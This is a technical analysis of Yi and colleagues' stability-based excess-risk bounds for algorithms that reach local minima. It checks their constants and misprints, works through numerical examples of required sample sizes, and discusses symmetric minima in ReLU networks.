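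If R is λ-strongly convex in a region around a local minimum w', then a small gradient at a point w in that region implies that R(w) is close to R(w'). The difference R(w) − R(w') is at most ‖∇R(w)‖^2/(2λ). For example, if λ = 1 and the gradient has norm 0.01, R(w) exceeds R(w') by at most 0.00005. The gradient does not bound the excess risk of w' itself.

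## A bound for any algorithm that reaches a local minimum

Mei and colleagues show that each local minimum of R_S lies near a local minimum of R, with a population risk at most about d log n/n higher. Yi and colleagues replace the factor d with log d. They use a covering argument to rule out extra minima of R_S, which requires a sample larger than some multiple of d. They then use stability to bound the generalisation gap at the remaining minima, one basin at a time.

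### Assumptions

The loss lies between 0 and M, and the parameters lie in a closed, bounded convex set of diameter D. Moving w by a distance t changes the loss of any example by at most L_0 t, its gradient by at most L_1 t and its Hessian by at most L_2 t. (L_0 and L_1 are the L and β of earlier sections.) At every local minimum of R, the curvature is at least λ in all directions.

For nonconvex losses, Yi and colleagues add a strict saddle condition. The gradient of R must have norm greater than some α on the boundary of the parameter set, and wherever the norm is at most α, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian must be at least λ or at most −λ. The boundary condition is slightly too weak as stated. The risk R(w) = w on the interval from 0 to 1 satisfies it, but the minimum is at 0, where R has no curvature. The proof requires every minimum to lie in the interior of the set, so that the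 gradient vanishes there.

These conditions make the number K of population minima finite. The Hessian of R stays positive definite within λ/L_2 of a minimum, so no other minimum can lie there, and K is at most (1 + 2DL_2/λ)^d. K can still be very large. For example, a sum of 20 two-basin losses, one for each of 20 parameters, has 2^20 minima, or about a million. Yi and colleagues let d grow with n but treat all the other quantities as fixed.

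An algorithm is called proper if it approximates local minima of R_S. For convex losses, this means the optimisation error tends to zero as training continues. For nonconvex losses, it means the iterates approach second-order stationary points. The definition does not restrict the step size, the number of steps or the method for escaping saddle points.

### Convex losses

Let w_t be the parameters after t steps and ε_t their expected optimisation error. Write ρ for λ/(4L_2), a distance within which R keeps at least three quarters of its curvature λ. For convex losses, Yi and colleagues prove that

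E[R(w_t) − R(w_pop)] ≤ ε_t + 4√2 (L_0/√λ)(1 + D/ρ)√ε_t + 8L_0^2/(λn) + L_0 D p,

where

p = 512L_0^2 L_2^2/(λ^4 n) + (128L_1^2/(λ^2 n))(5√(log d) + 4e log d/√n)^2.

The term 8L_0^2/(λn) is the usual stability bound for strongly convex losses, with a larger constant. On most samples, R_S is strongly convex near w_pop and has its minimum there, so replacing one example moves this minimum by a distance of order L_0/(λn). This can fail on samples where the gradient or Hessian of R_S at w_pop is too far from that of R, and the probability of drawing such a sample is at most p. On such a sample, replacing one example may change the loss by as much as L_0 D.

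The √ε_t term converts the optimisation error into a distance from the minimiser. If a convex function rises quadratically out to distance ρ, it keeps rising at least linearly beyond it. The factor 1 + D/ρ allows for iterates that are still far from the minimiser. Yi and colleagues think the square root is unavoidable, and the example with masked coordinates showed a case where it is.

When training has converged and d is large, the leading term is 3200 L_0 L_1^2 D log d/(λ^2 n). Another term contains 1/λ^4, whereas the bound for globally strongly convex losses has 1/λ. Yi and colleagues defend their bound by pointing out that λ is the curvature near the minimum, which can be much larger than the lowest curvature anywhere. For example, √(1 + w^2) has curvature 1 at its minimum but about 0.000001 at w = 100.

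A small change to the proof would improve the dependence on λ without losing the 1/n rate, although they say this seems infeasible with their techniques. Both parts of p bound a probability using a second moment, so the estimates fall only like 1/n. But at a single point, the probability that an average of n bounded gradients or Hessians is off by a fixed amount falls exponentially in n. With exponential inequalities, L_0 D p becomes negligible once n exceeds a multiple of both (L_1/λ)^2 log d and (L_0 L_2/λ^2)^2, up to logarithms. The remaining bound for a fully trained model is 8L_0^2/(λn), which has no log d and only one factor of 1/λ.

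Yi and colleagues combine their theorem with standard convergence rates for two algorithms. After t steps, gradient descent has an optimisation error of order 1/t, which gives an excess risk of order 1/√t + 1/n. SGD with step sizes proportional to 1/√t has an optimisation error of order 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors, which gives an excess risk of order t^(−1/4) + 1/n. Reaching the 1/n rate takes about n^2 steps of gradient descent or n^4 steps of SGD. For n = 10,000, that is 10^8 steps of gradient descent or 10^16 of SGD.

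The step count for gradient descent is far too high. On a typical sample, gradient descent enters the strongly convex region after a number of steps that does not depend on n. Its error then shrinks geometrically, so a number of additional steps proportional to log n is enough.

### One empirical minimum in each basin

Let w_1, …, w_K be the local minima of R. When K > 1, models trained on S and S' can end in different basins, so Yi and colleagues first study each basin separately. Let v_k minimise R_S over the ball of radius ρ around w_k.

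No practical algorithm can compute v_k, because it would need to know w_k. This does not matter for the proof, since the stability theorem holds for any rule that turns a sample into parameters. Yi and colleagues apply it to gradient descent confined to the ball, which converges to v_k whenever R_S is strongly convex there. They prove that v_k is a local minimum of R_S with probability at least 1 − p, and that its expected generalisation gap is at most

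b = 8L_0^2/(λn) + 3L_0 p min{D, λ/(2L_2)},

which is of order log d/n. (The published lemma multiplies the first term by a length as well, which gives it the wrong units. The convex theorem has the correct form.)

b depends only logarithmically on the dimension d because the proof compares the Hessians of R and R_S at one point, w_k, rather than over the whole parameter set.

### Ruling out other minima

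An algorithm could still end at a minimum of R_S that is not one of the v_k. Ruling this out requires comparing R_S and R over the whole parameter set, so the proof covers the set with about (3D/r)^d balls of radius r, where r is the smaller of λ/(8L_2) and α^2/(16L_0L_1).

Suppose that the gradient of R at w is longer than α. We use the inner products ⟨∇f(w,z_i), ∇R(w)⟩ to show that the gradient of R_S cannot vanish there. Each has an expectation above α^2 and an absolute value of at most L_0^2. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the deviation of an average of bounded terms, their average falls below 7α^2/8 with probability at most exp(−nα^4/(128L_0^4)). Moving w by r changes the average by at most α^2/8. So if the average is at least 7α^2/8 at every grid point in this region, it stays above α^2/2 throughout the region, and the gradient of R_S is longer than α^2/(2L_0).

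Where the gradient of R has norm at most α, the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian of R is either at least λ or at most −λ. If the Hessians of R_S and R differ by less than λ/2, the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian of R_S is above λ/2 or below −λ/2, respectively. A local minimum of R_S can then lie only where R also curves upwards in every direction. The sliding argument from Mei and colleagues' theorem shows that each such region contains as many minima of R_S as of R, so v_1, …, v_K are the only local minima of R_S.

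Yi and colleagues bound the probability that any of this fails by

2(3D/r)^d exp(−nα^4/(128L_0^4)) + 4d(3D/r)^d exp(−nλ^2/(128L_1^2)) + Kp.

The exponential terms are small only if n exceeds

128 d log(3D/r) × max(L_0^4/α^4, L_1^2/λ^2).

Dividing each inner product by the length of ∇R(w) before averaging avoids the fourth power of L_0/α. The exponent then contains α^2/L_0^2, as in the theorem of Mei and colleagues.

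The same lemma bounds the distance from an iterate w to the nearest local minimum of R_S, provided that the gradient of R_S at w is shorter than α^2/(2L_0) and every eigenvalue of its Hessian there is greater than −λ/2. The printed bound is λ/4 times the length of the gradient, but the factor should be 4/λ. For R_S(w) = w^2/2 and λ = 1, the distance from w to the minimum and the length of the gradient are both |w|, so the printed bound of |w|/4 is false.

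The correct factor comes from following the path of steepest descent from w. The two conditions on w ensure that R_S has curvature of at least λ/2 in every direction, and this remains true along the path. The gradient norm therefore shrinks exponentially at rate λ/2 or faster, so the path's length is at most 2/λ times the initial gradient norm. Yi and colleagues use 4/λ elsewhere in the paper, which is valid but twice as large as necessary, so the misprint does not affect their theorems.

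### The cost of choosing a basin

Each v_k has an expected gap of order log d/n, but an algorithm picks one of them after seeing the sample, so it may end up in a basin whose training loss is low by chance.

The two-basin loss (w^2 − 1)^2/4 − zw shows the effect. Let z be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let m be the sample mean. The minima of R_S lie near 1 + m/2 and −1 + m/2, and their gaps are about m + m^2/2 and −m + m^2/2, each with an expectation of about 1/(2n). ERM, however, returns the minimum with the same sign as m, so its gap is about |m| + m^2/2, with an expectation of about 0.80/√n.

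Yi and colleagues make no assumption about how the algorithm chooses among the K minima, so they sum the expected absolute gaps at all of them. In their appendix C.3, each gap contributes 2M/√n in addition to b, and these contributions total 2KM/√n.

We can see where the square root comes from by splitting the gap at v_k into three parts:

R(v_k) − R_S(v_k) = [R(v_k) − R(w_k)]
+ [R_S(w_k) − R_S(v_k)]
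+ [R(w_k) − R_S(w_k)].

The brackets R(v_k) − R(w_k) and R_S(w_k) − R_S(v_k) are never negative, because w_k minimises R over the ball and v_k minimises R_S. The remaining bracket, the sampling error at a fixed point, has mean zero, so the other two have a combined expectation of at most b. But the sampling error's standard deviation can be as large as M/(2√n), and positive and negative errors don't cancel in the expected absolute gap. That gap is therefore at most b + M/(2√n), which already reduces the constant in front of M/√n by a factor of four.

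Adding the errors over all minima is also wasteful, since the algorithm returns only one. The largest of K such sampling errors has an expectation of at most M√(log K/(2n)). The expected gap at the chosen minimum is therefore at most

M√(log K/(2n)) + Kb.

For K = 1,000, the part of the bound that shrinks like 1/√n is about 1.9M/√n, instead of 2,000M/√n. If K grows exponentially with d, then log K is proportional to d and this part is of order √(d/n), the same as the general baseline. Minima that have the same loss on every example, such as w and −w in PCA, count only once toward K because their sampling errors are equal.

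A uniform bound on the excess risk cannot improve on 1/√n, even for ERM with K = 2. In the two-basin example, let z have mean 1/√n instead of zero. The right-hand basin is now better by about 2/√n, but ERM picks the left-hand one whenever the sample mean is negative. The expected excess risk is about 0.32/√n, as it was for the linear loss earlier. Curvature inside the basins does not improve this rate, because the difficulty is in telling which basin is deeper.

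### The complete bound

Let u_t be the local minimum of R_S nearest to the trained parameters w_t. The excess risk splits into

[R(w_t) − R(u_t)] + [R(u_t) − R_S(u_t)] + [R_S(u_t) − R_S(w_emp)] + [R_S(w_emp) − R(w_pop)],

and the last bracket is at most zero on average. Yi and colleagues' bound for nonconvex losses has the following terms, up to constants.

| Term | What it accounts for |
|---|---|
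| (L_0/λ) × expected gradient length of R_S at w_t | training that stops before it reaches u_t |
| 2KM/√n | choosing among K basins after seeing the sample |
| K log d/n | the gap within each basin, and samples on which a basin loses its minimum |
| exp(−n(c_1 − d/n)) | samples on which R_S has extra minima |
| E[R_S(u_t) − R_S(w_emp)] | ending in a basin that is not the deepest on the training data |

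The exponential term comes from the covering argument. The threshold c_1 is the smaller of α^4/(128L_0^4) and λ^2/(128L_1^2), divided by log(3D/r). The term equals 1 at d/n = c_1, so it is negligible only when d/n is clearly below c_1, not whenever d/n ≤ c_1, as Yi and colleagues say. If d/n is at most c_1/2, for example, the term falls exponentially in n.

No term in Yi and colleagues' bound grows with training time, unlike in earlier stability bounds for SGD. Longer training affects the bound only by reducing the expected gradient length. Zhu and colleagues note that known stability guarantees for randomised algorithms on smooth nonconvex losses are of order T/n after T steps, so they give little information once T exceeds n.

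The term E[R_S(u_t) − R_S(w_emp)] need not shrink. In their introduction, Yi and colleagues state a bound of order 1/√n, plus the exponential term, on the excess risk of any proper algorithm. This bound holds for the generalisation gap but not for the excess risk. The earlier two-basin example with mean 0.1 satisfies all their assumptions when w and z are bounded, yet gradient descent started at −0.5 is proper and keeps an excess risk of about 0.20. The full theorem accounts for this through the last term in the table.

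A different split of the excess risk avoids the 1/√n term. Suppose u_t = v_k, and compare it with the population minimum w_k in the same basin. Since the expected value of R(v_k) − R(w_k) is at most b for each k, its expectation at the chosen minimum is at most Kb. Apart from unfinished training and rare samples, the expected excess risk is therefore at most

E[R(w_k) − R(w_pop)] + Kb,

where k is the basin that the algorithm chooses. Any proper algorithm thus performs almost as well as the population minimum in its basin, to within order K log d/n. The quantity that can remain large is the difference in depth between that population minimum and the best one. For ERM, E[R_S(u_t) − R_S(w_emp)] is zero but this difference can still be of order 1/√n, as in the example with mean 1/√n.

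### When all minima are equally good

If R_S has no spurious local minima, a proper algorithm reaches the global minimum of R_S and the last term in the table disappears. Yi and colleagues prove in appendix C.3 that 2KM/√n disappears as well, which leaves an excess risk of order 1/n up to logarithmic factors. They require the absence of spurious local minima only with high probability.

The expected value of R_S(v_k) lies between R(w_k) − b and R(w_k). If all the v_k have the same empirical risk, except on a fraction q of samples, their expected empirical risks differ by at most qM. The risks of any two population minima then differ by at most b + qM, so the basin the algorithm enters has little effect on the risk it reaches. Its expected excess risk is at most (K + 1)b + qM, plus the exponential term and the term for unfinished training. A 1/n rate therefore requires q to be of order 1/n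 or smaller.

This argument suggests a weaker condition: equally deep population minima are enough for the 1/n rate, even if the empirical minima differ in depth. For example, in the two-basin loss with mean zero, R_S has a spurious minimum whenever m is not zero, but both of its minima have an excess risk of about m^2/4, or 1/(4n) on average. An algorithm may pick either one, even though their training losses typically differ by order 1/√n.

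### Constants that grow with the dimension

Yi and colleagues describe their bounds as "dimensional insensitive" and apply them to problems where d is of the same order as n. This requires that L_0, L_1 and the other constants not grow with d, which excludes many common models.

At a population minimum, the expected Hessian has d eigenvalues of at least λ, so its trace is at least λd. In linear regression with loss (y − w·x)^2/2, the Hessian for one example is xx^T, which has only one nonzero eigenvalue, equal to its trace. Some examples therefore have an eigenvalue of at least λd, so L_1 is at least λd. The threshold c_1 then shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^2, and the covering argument requires n to exceed a multiple of d^3. The leading term of the convex bound also grows to at least 3200 L_0 D d^2 log d/n.

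The same calculation applies to generalised linear regression and robust regression, which Yi and colleagues give as examples that satisfy their assumptions. These models satisfy the assumptions for each fixed d, but the constants cannot stay the same as d grows. More generally, if the Hessian of each example has rank at most k, then L_1 is at least λd/k. The constants can therefore stay fixed only if the Hessian of a single example has rank at least a fixed fraction of d.

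Estimating the mean of vectors in the unit ball meets this condition, because the Hessian of the loss ‖w − z‖^2/2 is the identity for every example. If each coordinate of z has variance 1 instead, the Hessian is unchanged but L_0^2 is at least d, so the term 8L_0^2/(λn) is at least 8d/n.

This is why the theorem does not contradict the earlier results, such as those of Asgari and colleagues, in which d is proportional to n and the excess risk does not tend to zero. Those results assume Gaussian inputs, for which L_1 has no finite bound, and truncating the inputs still leaves L_1 of order d.

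Yi and colleagues extend their result to d much larger than n when the parameters lie in an ℓ1 ball, where the absolute values of the coordinates sum to at most some B. Covering this ball takes far fewer small balls than covering a Euclidean one. About (2d + 1)^(B^2/r^2) balls of radius r are enough, because every point in the ℓ1 ball is within r of an average of about B^2/r^2 points, each chosen from its corners and the origin. The covering term in the exponent falls from d log(3D/r) to (B^2/r^2) log(2d + 1). With B = 1, D = 2, r = 0.01 and a million parameters, it falls from 6.4 million to about 145,000.

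However, the ℓ1 constraint does not remove the problem with L_1. In linear regression with d > n, the Hessian of R_S has rank at most n, so some of its eigenvalues are zero and it cannot be within λ/2 of a population Hessian whose eigenvalues are all at least λ. The extension therefore does not cover sparse linear regression, the standard use of an ℓ1 constraint.

### Comparison with other bounds

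The table compares the assumptions and rates. The rates refer to excess risk unless stated otherwise and omit constants and most logarithms.

| Result | Condition on the risk | Algorithm | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence, as stated by Feldman | bounded and Lipschitz loss | any | √(d/n) for the generalisation gap |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | strongly convex loss | ERM | 1/(λn) |
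| Hardt and colleagues | convex and smooth loss | one pass of SGD | 1/√n |
| Charles and Papailiopoulos | PL for every sample, zero gradient at the minimisers | ERM | 1/(μn) |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | QG for every sample | optimisation error at most ρ | 1/(μn) + L√(2ρ/μ), with high probability |
| Zhu and colleagues | strongly convex and smooth loss | ERM | R(w_pop)/n + 1/n^2, with high probability |
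| Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz | empirical risk strict saddle, also with one example removed | any that reaches a local minimum | 1/(λn) |
| Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz | population risk strict saddle | ERM | d/n |
| Mei and colleagues | population risk strongly Morse | any that reaches a local minimum | d/n above a nearby population minimum |
| Yi and colleagues | convex loss, population minimum not degenerate | any with optimisation error ε_t | 1/n + √ε_t |
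| Yi and colleagues | population risk strict saddle, empirical risk without spurious minima | any proper algorithm | 1/n, if d/n is below c_1 |
| Yi and colleagues | population risk strict saddle | any proper algorithm | K/√n + E[R_S(u_t) − R_S(w_emp)], if d/n is below c_1 |

Yi and colleagues argue that their convex result is consistent with Feldman's lower bound, which grows with the dimension, because their assumptions exclude the counterexamples behind it. They do exclude the random-halves construction, where the loss is constant near the origin and the population minima are degenerate. Burla and Livni's problem is strongly convex, but its λ shrinks as n grows, whereas Yi and colleagues keep λ fixed.

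Later work on faster rates has mostly returned to assuming stronger global conditions. For example, the 2025 paper on 1/n^2 rates by Zhu, Yi and colleagues assumes the PL condition. For general nonconvex losses, Chen and colleagues cite 2026 bounds by Lei and co-authors that depend on the optimisation error and the local curvature at the algorithm's output.

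## The size of the bound in worked numbers

The rates in the comparison table omit constants, but the constants determine whether a bound is informative at a realistic sample size. Yi and colleagues do not evaluate their bound numerically, so we calculated the numbers below from their formulas.

### Two basins and 100 examples

In the two-basin example, let z be normal with mean 0.1 and variance 1, so that the sample mean m differs from 0.1 by about 1/√n. If R has curvature c at a local minimum, this error moves the minimum of R_S by about (m − 0.1)/c. The population risk at the shifted minimum is higher by c/2 times the square of that distance, which is 1/(2cn) on average. The curvature is 2.29 at the right-hand minimum and 1.68 at the left-hand one, so the average increase in either basin is about 1/(4n), or 0.0025 at n = 100.

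Ending in the left-hand basin adds 0.20 to the excess risk at any sample size. ERM selects that basin when m is negative. Gradient descent started at −0.5 ends there whenever m is below 0.375, which happens in 99.7% of samples at n = 100.

| n | Cost within a basin | Expected cost of the wrong basin, ERM | Expected cost of the wrong basin, gradient descent from −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.032 | 0.20 |
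| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.00016 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.000025 | below 10^(−23) | 0.20 |

The theorem requires a bounded loss, so let z be 1.1 or −0.9 with equal probability and restrict w to the interval from −1.5 to 1.5. Then K = 2, L_0 is about 3, L_1 = 5.75, L_2 = 9, and the loss has a range of M ≈ 3.4. The strict saddle condition holds with α = 0.24 and λ = 0.5. At n = 100, the term 2KM/√n is 1.3, but no w in the interval has an excess risk above 0.64. The sharper version from the previous section, M√(log K/(2n)), is 0.20.

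The exponential term is much worse. The covering argument uses a grid of about 43,000 points, and the failure probability at each point falls only like exp(−3.3 × 10^(−7) n), so the term stays above 1 until n reaches about 34 million. But in the earlier calculation with normal z, 100 examples were almost always enough for the stationary points of R and R_S to match.

### Examples per parameter

For a problem with many parameters, suppose L_0 = L_1 = L_2 = 1, λ = α = 0.1, D = 10 and M = 1. Four steps give the sample size needed to rule out extra minima.

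1. The grid radius r is the smaller of λ/(8L_2) = 0.0125 and α^2/(16L_0L_1) = 0.000625.
2. Hence 3D/r = 48,000, and its logarithm is about 10.8.
3. The Hessian condition multiplies this logarithm by 128L_1^2/λ^2 = 12,800, which gives 138,000 examples per parameter. Yi and colleagues double this number to absorb a factor of 4d, so their threshold is about 276,000.
4. The gradient condition multiplies the logarithm by 128L_0^4/α^4 = 1.28 million, which gives about 14 million examples per parameter.

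Yi and colleagues leave the gradient condition out of their threshold because they treat the Hessian term as the leading one. With these constants, the gradient condition requires 50 times as many examples as their threshold.

Language models have some of the highest ratios of data to parameters in machine learning. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) lists the ratio for 257 base models. Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the median was about 6,800 training tokens per parameter for models below one billion parameters, 1,040 for those between one and ten billion, and 210 for those between ten and 100 billion. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-230M* (June 2026) announced an extreme case, a model with 230 million parameters trained on 19 trillion tokens, or about 82,600 per parameter. That ratio is less than a third of 276,000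 and about 1/170 of 14 million.

Even these ratios overstate the amount of data, because the theorem assumes independent examples and each token depends on the tokens before it. Counting documents instead of tokens divides the ratios by about 2,100, the average number of tokens per document in the validation set of Huang and colleagues. Liquid AI's model then has about 39 examples per parameter, and the median for models with one to ten billion parameters is about 0.5.

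Other theorems handle the dependence between tokens directly. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses a martingale inequality, which allows each token's loss to depend on earlier tokens, and relies on how far the model can be compressed. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025) compares each text with an artificial "ghost" sequence whose tokens are independent given the original text.

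If there are two or more population minima, more favourable constants cannot lower Yi and colleagues' threshold below 256 log 96, or about 1,170 examples per parameter. The curvature λ cannot exceed L_1, and they prove that any two population minima are at least 4λ/L_2 apart. D is therefore at least 4λ/L_2, and 3D/r is at least 96.

Their own experiments fall far short of this. They trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier with about 60,000 parameters, on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, which is 0.8 examples per parameter. Even with the most favourable constants, the exponential term is at least e^273,000. The gap between training and test loss levelled off during training, as one would expect from a bound that does not grow with the number of steps. But the experiment barely tests the bound itself, because the bound is far above any loss the network could have.

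### The terms with log d

In the convex theorem, the leading term 3200L_0L_1^2D log d/(λ^2n) is 3.2 million × log d/n for the constants above. With a million parameters, log d is 13.8, so this term falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 44 million. The term with 1/λ^4 does not contain d, but it requires about 51 million examples to fall below 1.

The nonconvex bound contains similar terms, which total about 20 million/n with K = 1 and a million parameters. They add little to the sample size that the covering argument requires, which is 14 million examples per parameter, or 1.4 × 10^13 overall.

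### Counting the minima

A network computes the same function if we reorder the hidden units in a layer and move their incoming and outgoing weights with them. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) uses the fact that a layer of m units with distinct biases has m! such arrangements. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) cites an estimate that the number of equivalent minima grows factorially with width.

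With ten hidden units, a single minimum has 10! = 3,628,800 copies. If K equals this number, the term 2KM/√n is below M only when n exceeds 4K^2, or about 5.3 × 10^13. K also multiplies the terms of order 1/n. For a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and one output, which has 121 parameters, those terms are about 14 million × K/n with the constants above, so they fall below 1 only when n exceeds about 5 × 10^13.

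The natural fix is to count all copies of a minimum as one, as with w and −w in PCA. This works for both kinds of term because copies have equal gaps and their basins lose their minima on the same samples. The samples are the same because permuting the units only reorders the entries of the gradient and the Hessian. If all the minima are copies of one another, K becomes 1, and 2M/√n is less than M when n > 4.

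The repair hardly changes the covering requirement. We can restrict the grid to parameters whose hidden biases are in descending order, a region that Shen shows is 1/10! of the volume. This subtracts log 10! ≈ 15 from d log(3D/r), which is about 1,300 for the network with 121 parameters.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) obtains a larger reduction by covering functions instead of parameters. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not alter the network's function. This lowers the effective number of parameters by one per hidden unit, from 121 to 111 here. The reduction does not carry over to the proof of Yi and colleagues, which has to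 control Hessians, because, as Deng and colleagues note, rescaling can change the largest Hessian eigenvalue without changing the function.

Equal population risk is not enough for two minima to count as one. For example, take the sum of 20 two-basin losses, one for each of 20 parameters, where each parameter has its own independent z equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. All 2^20 population minima are equally deep, but their empirical risks differ because each depends on the sample means in its own way. At n = 10,000 and with each parameter between −1.5 and 1.5:

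- the expected generalisation gap of ERM is about 0.16
- M√(log K/(2n)) is about 1.6
- 2KM/√n is about 1.3 million.

The expected excess risk of ERM is only about 0.0005, because the basins are equally deep.

Replacing K with log K thus helps even without exact symmetry. The same replacement works in the terms of order 1/n. On samples where R_S stays strongly convex in each basin, its minimizer in basin k lies within (2/λ)‖∇R_S(w_k)‖ of w_k. The largest of these K gradient norms is only of order L_0√(log K/n), so the excess risk within the basins is of order L_0^2L_1 log K/(λ^2n).

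### How much sharper inequalities gain

Much of the sample size in these examples comes from the choice of inequalities. In the covering argument, a grid radius of 0.0125 is enough if we divide each inner product by the length of the population gradient. The grid then has about 2,400^d points, and we can allow a sampling error of up to 0.075 at each. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a larger gradient error by exp(−0.0028n), so about 2,800 examples per parameter are enough. Bernstein's inequality for matrices, which takes the variance into account, gives about 2,900 for the Hessian.

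The table shows how many examples are needed for each part of the bound to fall below 1, with a million parameters and the same constants as before. The sharper versions of the two convex terms use the exponential inequalities at a single point described in the previous section.

| Part of the bound | As published | With sharper inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Extra minima, gradient condition | 1.4 × 10^13 | 2.8 × 10^9 |
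| Extra minima, Hessian condition | 1.4 × 10^11 | 2.9 × 10^9 |
| Convex theorem, log d term | 44 million | 57,000 |
| Convex theorem, 1/λ^4 term | 51 million | 30 million |
| Sampling error when choosing among 10! minima | 5.3 × 10^13 | 8 |

However, the covering requirement is still proportional to d. A ratio of 2,900 is below the median of 6,800 tokens per parameter for language models with under a billion parameters, but those tokens are not independent, and we have no evidence that the constants in our example hold for such models.

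### What "dimension insensitive" means

So far we have held the constants fixed as d grows. The previous section showed that this is impossible in linear regression, where L_1 is at least λd. Suppose the inputs have 100 independent coordinates, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, the noise is also 1 or −1, and the parameters stay within distance 1 of the true ones. With the loss (y − w·x)^2/2, we have λ = 1, D = 2, L_1 = 100 and L_0 = 110. The log d term is then about 3.2 × 10^10/n, so it falls below 1 only after 32 billion examples. Least squares has an expected excess risk of about d/(2n), which is 0.005 at n = 10,000. Doubling the number of coordinates doubles the excess risk of least squares but makes the log d term about nine times larger.

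For mean estimation in the unit ball, the constants stay fixed as the dimension d grows: λ = L_1 = 1 and L_0 = D = 2. The log d term is then 12,800 log d/n. Raising d from a thousand to a million only doubles this term, from about 88,000/n to 177,000/n. The true excess risk of the sample mean is at most 1/(2n) in any dimension.

The convex bound is thus "dimension insensitive" for mean estimation in the unit ball but not for linear regression. For nonconvex losses, the required sample size grows in proportion to the dimension d even when the constants are fixed.

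### Where the faster rate helps

The faster rate is most useful for convex losses. With a million parameters, 200 million examples and the constants from the table, the published bound for a fully trained model is about 0.48, worse than the √(d/n) baseline of 0.07. With exponential inequalities, the bound is about 8L_0^2/(λn), or 0.0000004. The bound of Carmon and colleagues for convex ERM, which does not assume curvature, is about 0.005 if we ignore constants and logarithms. The published bound does not show the large improvement possible in this case because its constants are loose.

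For nonconvex losses, the bound improves on the baseline √(d/n) only at sample sizes where the baseline is already small. The baseline is about 0.0003 at the threshold of 14 million examples per parameter, and about 0.02 at the sharper threshold of 2,900. With a million parameters, K = 2 and 2.8 × 10^13 examples, the published bound on the generalisation gap after complete training is about 0.000002, while the baseline is about 0.0002. Neither figure includes the extra risk from ending in a poor basin.

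## The shape of minima in neural networks

The numbers in the previous section are based on the assumption that the population minima are isolated and that the risk curves upwards around them in every direction. Some small neural networks have such minima, but most networks in practical use do not, because certain joint changes to their parameters leave the risk unchanged.

### A student as wide as its teacher

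In a teacher-student problem, one network (the teacher) labels the inputs and another (the student) learns from the labels. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, study a teacher that computes relu(v_1·x) + … + relu(v_k·x), the summed output of k ReLU units. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the vectors v_j have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The student has the same form with its own weight vectors w_i, and its population risk is

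R(w) = ½ E(Σ relu(w_i·x) − Σ relu(v_j·x))^2.

If the student also has k units, its global minima are the k! orderings of the teacher's vectors. Safran and colleagues prove that every eigenvalue of the Hessian at these points is at least 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, for any k and any number of inputs.

We can check this constant directly. The student makes no errors at a global minimum, so the curvature there depends only on how much the output changes. If we move each w_i in a direction g_i, the mean square of the first-order change is

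¼ Σ‖g_i‖^2 + ¼ ‖Σ g_i‖^2 + (1/(2π)) Σ_{i≠j} ((g_i·v_i)(g_j·v_j) + (g_i·v_j)(g_j·v_i)).

The sum over i ≠ j is never below −Σ‖g_i‖^2, which gives the bound.

Safran and Shamir proved in 2017 that this problem also has spurious minima, and found that gradient descent often gets stuck in them when the student has k units. The 2020 paper reports runs of gradient descent from 500 random starts for each k from 6 to 100. Every minimum these runs reached, global or spurious, had a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues.

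These are the isolated basins of unequal depth that the bound of Yi and colleagues describes. But their theorem does not apply as stated, because it requires each example's loss to have a Hessian that changes gradually, and a ReLU unit has a kink wherever w_i·x = 0. Averaging over Gaussian inputs smooths out the kinks in the population risk, but the empirical risk still has them.

### An excess-risk bound for the student

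*Excess Risk of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks in Teacher-Student Settings* (Akiyama and Suzuki, 2022) proves an excess-risk bound for a similar problem. The inputs lie on the unit sphere in p dimensions, the labels contain bounded noise, and teacher and student both have k ≤ p units. Each unit now has an output weight, so the student computes Σ a_i relu(w_i·x).

Training has two phases. The first is gradient descent with weight decay and added Gaussian noise, which lets the parameters leave poor basins. When this phase succeeds, each teacher unit has a student unit close to it. The algorithm then multiplies each w_i by |a_i| and replaces a_i with its sign (1 or −1), which leaves the network's function unchanged. In the second phase, plain gradient descent trains only the w_i, starting inside a region where the risk is strongly convex.

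For a fixed teacher, the resulting excess risk is of order k^5 log n/n with high probability. No estimator whose predictions are linear in the labels, including any kernel method, can match the 1/n rate over the whole class of teachers. Akiyama and Suzuki prove that the worst-case excess risk of such estimators shrinks no faster than about n^(−(p+2)/(2p+2)), which is n^(−2/3) for p = 2 and approaches 1/√n as p grows. This is because a linear estimator does no better on the class of teachers than on the larger class of all their averages, and the average of two networks with k units can need 2k units.

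The bound's conditions depend on p, although p does not appear explicitly in the bound itself. For fixed k, the required sample size grows exponentially with p, and the number of steps in the first phase grows exponentially with p^2. Akiyama and Suzuki nevertheless describe the computation as polynomial.

Their experiment needed far less. They used 10 inputs, 10 units and 1,000 examples, and ran 1,000 noisy steps. The test loss fell and then levelled off during these steps, and began to fall again when the second phase started. For this experiment, k^5 log n/n is about 690 before multiplying by any constant, while a model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of about 0.34.

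### Rescaling creates a flat direction

The step between the two phases removes a flat direction that every ReLU network has when all its layers are trained. The direction is flat because, as described in the previous section, rescaling a unit's weights from (a, w) to (a/c, cw) for any positive c does not change the function.

Suppose there is one unit, the input is always 1 and the target is 1. For positive w, the risk is

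R(a,w) = (aw − 1)^2/2,

and its minima form the curve aw = 1. The Hessian at a point on this curve has rows (w^2, 1) and (1, a^2). Its eigenvalues are a^2 + w^2 and 0, and the zero belongs to the direction (a, −w), which runs along the curve.

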